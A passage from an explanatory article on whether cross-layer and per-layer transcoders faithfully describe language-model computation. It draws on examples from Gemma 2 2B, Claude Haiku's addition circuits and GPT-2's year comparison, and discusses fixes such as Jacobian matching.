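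Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed about equally to the most likely next token, while with a CLT nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the CLT is unfaithful. Even a faithful CLT should shift contributions to earlier layers, because it merges repeated copies of the same signal into the first one. The two sets of transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training could explain some of the result.

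Their most detailed case is a passage from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B continues with "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT's graph, which connected the answer mainly to early features for individual tokens. From the CLT's graph, the model seems only to recite the licence, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that it combines general grammar with some memorisation.

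Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this passage. The steering results make that harder to believe, at least for the verb features, because those features affect the model's output on text it can't have memorised.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that the CLT might be unfaithful to 18L on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. They write that the CLT is unfaithful here if the reinforcement also happens in 18L.

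### Replies and possible repairs

One reader of the post asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives different answers from the original network, such as values between −1 and 1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues liked the test but defined faithfulness more strictly, requiring the CLT to use the same method as the network. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and their outputs would match on every input.

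Another reader objected that the licence example shows only that the CLT missed one feature. The authors replied that this was their point, because the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features of that kind. A single example can't show that the omissions are systematic, and the authors said they were working on more examples.

They think the most promising fix is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring the length of the joined vector, so that *N* equal vectors would count *N* times as much as one. They had not tested this, but a third reader tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

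The tanh in Anthropic's penalty may explain why. In the invented sum, the repair raises the shortcut's total length from 1.41 to 2, but tanh(2) is 0.96, well below the penalty of 1.52 for two features. Because tanh levels off, the extra writing adds little to the penalty however the researchers measure its length.

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five would reduce the number of decoder matrices from over 3,000 to about 400, so training would also take less compute. Features could still skip steps, but only within those five layers.

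### Memorised points in a single layer

A transcoder can also misrepresent the computation when it replaces only one layer. Olah shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in a vector, using two ReLU neurons per entry as in the Pizza algorithm. When he trained a transcoder on random sparse vectors, it recovered almost exactly these neurons. He then made one vector, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to *p* as a whole and outputs *p*, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. The transcoder had memorised *p*, although the original network processes it the same way as any other vector.

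The reason is again the sparsity penalty. Without the datapoint feature, *p* activates three features, one for each nonzero entry, but with it *p* needs only one. Olah found that such features depend on the product of how often the vector repeats and how strongly training favours sparsity.

A hypothetical datapoint feature shows the error this causes. Suppose its activity is ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), it writes that value to each of the first three entries, and no other feature is active nearby. For (1, 1, 1), its activity is 1, so it correctly writes (1, 1, 1). For (1, 1, 0.5), its activity is 0.5, so it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The correct output is (1, 1, 0.5), so lowering the third input has wrongly lowered the first two outputs.

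This mistake is visible in the derivatives even at *p* itself, where the output is correct. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three entries, the real network and the transcoder have the Jacobians

| | Real network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

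The output error is zero, but six of the nine derivatives are wrong. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖*J*_MLP − *J*_transcoder‖².

Here that term would be 6. Computing full Jacobians for a language model would take far too much computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector *v* and compares the results. The average over many random vectors gives the same penalty up to a constant factor.

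In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, although some of the remaining features pointed in slightly wrong directions. Olah lists two complications for real models. A transcoder could match the derivatives artificially, using features that have large weights but are barely active. Also, some derivatives of a network in superposition are only interference, so a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce that noise too. He calls the note very preliminary.

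The method should also discourage the shortcut in the two-step sum if it is applied at every layer. In the original model, the output of layer 8 changes when the "6+9" signal in its input changes, but in the shortcut solution the corresponding derivative is zero because no feature reads that signal. Olah tested only a single layer, so it is not yet known whether this would work for a CLT.

### What this means for lookup-table features

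Haiku's CLT learned its 6+9 features under conditions similar to those that produce datapoint features. The same pairs of digits recur in many sums, and training favours a solution with few active features. A 6+9 feature covers at least 100 of the 10,000 sums, so it isn't a memorised sum. But these conditions would favour such features even if Haiku computed last digits with waves that are active on most sums.

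Running all 10,000 sums can't rule out that the CLT and Haiku compute the last digit differently, because a table with 100 entries and a rotation around a circle give the same last digit for every pair of whole numbers. Operand plots describe the CLT's features completely on these sums, but they don't show that Haiku's neurons divide the computation in the same way. Swapping 6+9 features for 9+9 features changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, but that result is also compatible with either method, because the 9+9 features write roughly what Haiku's MLPs write for such sums, however the MLPs compute it.

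Moving an operand by half a digit could reveal a difference between the transcoder and the real MLPs, much like the reader's proposal for the Boolean network. The transcoder wasn't trained on such inputs, so its output might diverge from that of the MLPs. Jacobian matching addresses the same weakness during training by comparing how the two respond to small changes.

Olah treats faithfulness and simplicity as separate questions. If Haiku represents digits on a circle and the CLT divides that circle into ten parts, the features are a clumsy but accurate description. If no part of Haiku responds to particular pairs of digits, the CLT's lookup step is wrong. Some neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do respond to particular combinations of remainders, so a step like a table lookup is plausible in at least one language model. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which case applies to Haiku.

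### Tests on mechanisms that were already known

The most direct check is to trace a circuit already known from other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

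Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The replacement model's top token was right 59% of the time, and 79 features were active on average. The researchers traced the attribution graph for the starting year 1711 and collected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and measured how much each feature promoted every possible answer.

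The researchers used the graph to find relevant features. Several fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence, in prices and measurements as well as dates. They also found features for odd and even numbers, which they had not expected.

The match with the known neurons was only partial. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer 18 promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. The known neurons promote different numbers depending on the starting year. The feature does fire most strongly on texts that fit a greater-than rule. Goodfire suggests that its measured effect on the answers may not match this pattern because the measurement isolates one feature, while many features act together in the model.

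Another feature does depend on the starting year, but it is active only for years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. If other features cover other ranges, the CLT has divided one comparison into many narrow cases, much as a CLT replaced a general rule with a table in the Boolean network. The evidence is limited because the researchers took their features from a single prompt and picked the clearest by hand. Dunefsky and colleagues had also found features for ranges of years with a per-layer transcoder on this task, so the narrow ranges may come from sparsity rather than from writing across layers.

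Networks trained on modular addition would be a stricter test, because researchers know their algorithm in much more detail. If a network adds using sine and cosine waves but its transcoder has a lookup table, with a separate feature for each small group of operand pairs, the table must come from the transcoder. A brief search found no study that trains transcoders on such networks.

An existing test could also show whether the transcoder depends on the same frequencies as the network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* keeps only the strongest input frequencies in networks that add mod 31 and counts how many each network needs to recover 95% of its accuracy. The average was 6.7 for ordinary training (backpropagation with the Adam optimiser) and 9.3 for an alternative learning rule. If a faithful transcoder replaced the hidden layer, the network should need about as many frequencies as before, and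 the same ones.

### Features that never appear in the graph

However accurate the transcoder is, an attribution graph shows only active features, and a model may give an answer because a feature has been suppressed. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include the "can't answer" features, even though they are inactive on that question.

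Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one of the two. That works if a researcher already suspects what the model has suppressed. They also suggest a more general search for features that a single ablation would activate.

This problem is more manageable for addition because a feature whose inactivity matters for 36+59 will usually be active on some other sum. Running all 10,000 sums therefore gives a list of candidates. A researcher could add these to the graph for 36+59 and check which receive strong negative input. If features for sums near 85 or 105 do, the size path would work partly by ruling out wrong answers.

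Reconstruction errors are a different limitation. A researcher can add a suppressed feature to the graph because the CLT contains it, but anything the CLT failed to learn appears only as an unlabelled error node.

### Features that are too narrow

Larger CLTs capture more of the model, but they also tend to divide one concept among many features, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature fired on only some. The features became more specific as the CLT grew.

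A related problem is feature absorption: in some cases where a general feature should activate, a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for US cities may stay off for New York and Los Angeles.

Both problems make it harder to tell whether a model uses the same mechanism on different prompts. Suppose the CLT has three "sum ends in 5" features, each for a different range of sums. The graphs for 16+29 and 86+99 could then have no sum feature in common, even if Haiku computes both sums the same way. This split would be visible in operand plots, because each feature's plot would show only some of the 20 diagonals, but there is no such complete plot for "during".

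The usual workaround is to group features into supernodes, but researchers have to do this by hand for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will need dictionaries with several levels, in which general and specific features coexist. They suggest that "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, a recent design, may help.

By an often-quoted estimate, attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement, not a measured rate, and it would probably differ for other models and kinds of prompt. The published cases are a favourable selection. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on behaviours in which the model's choice of where to attend was not the crucial step.

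### Starting from the model's own weights

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid a substitute network by splitting the model's trained weights into components, rather than training new features to imitate an MLP. Shi and colleagues count it as one of four families of methods for recovering features, alongside probes, sparse dictionaries and functional replacements such as transcoders.

If a method splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, running all the components together reproduces the model exactly on any input, familiar or not. A transcoder is not guaranteed to do this. Even with such a method, though, an explanation has to use only a few components at a time, and the choice of components can still be misleading. At the time of the circuit-tracing work, Ameisen and colleagues said the approach had had initial success in small-scale settings.

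Even in models trained to be easier to interpret, the circuits researchers find may not compute the way the model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines language models trained with most of their weights at zero, which leaves few enough connections to read directly. Researchers find circuits in these models by pruning everything that a task doesn't seem to need. The post gives four lines of evidence that the pruned circuits don't work the way the full models do, and warns against judging a method only by how small its circuits are and how well they perform.

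Shi and colleagues grade the results of all four families on one scale, from claims that a feature is present in a network's activations to explanations of the network's computation. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The two paths in Haiku's graph for 36+59 have that kind of support. The claim that Haiku finds the last digit in a table has less support, because the interventions changed the transcoder's 6+9 features and not the neurons those features summarise.
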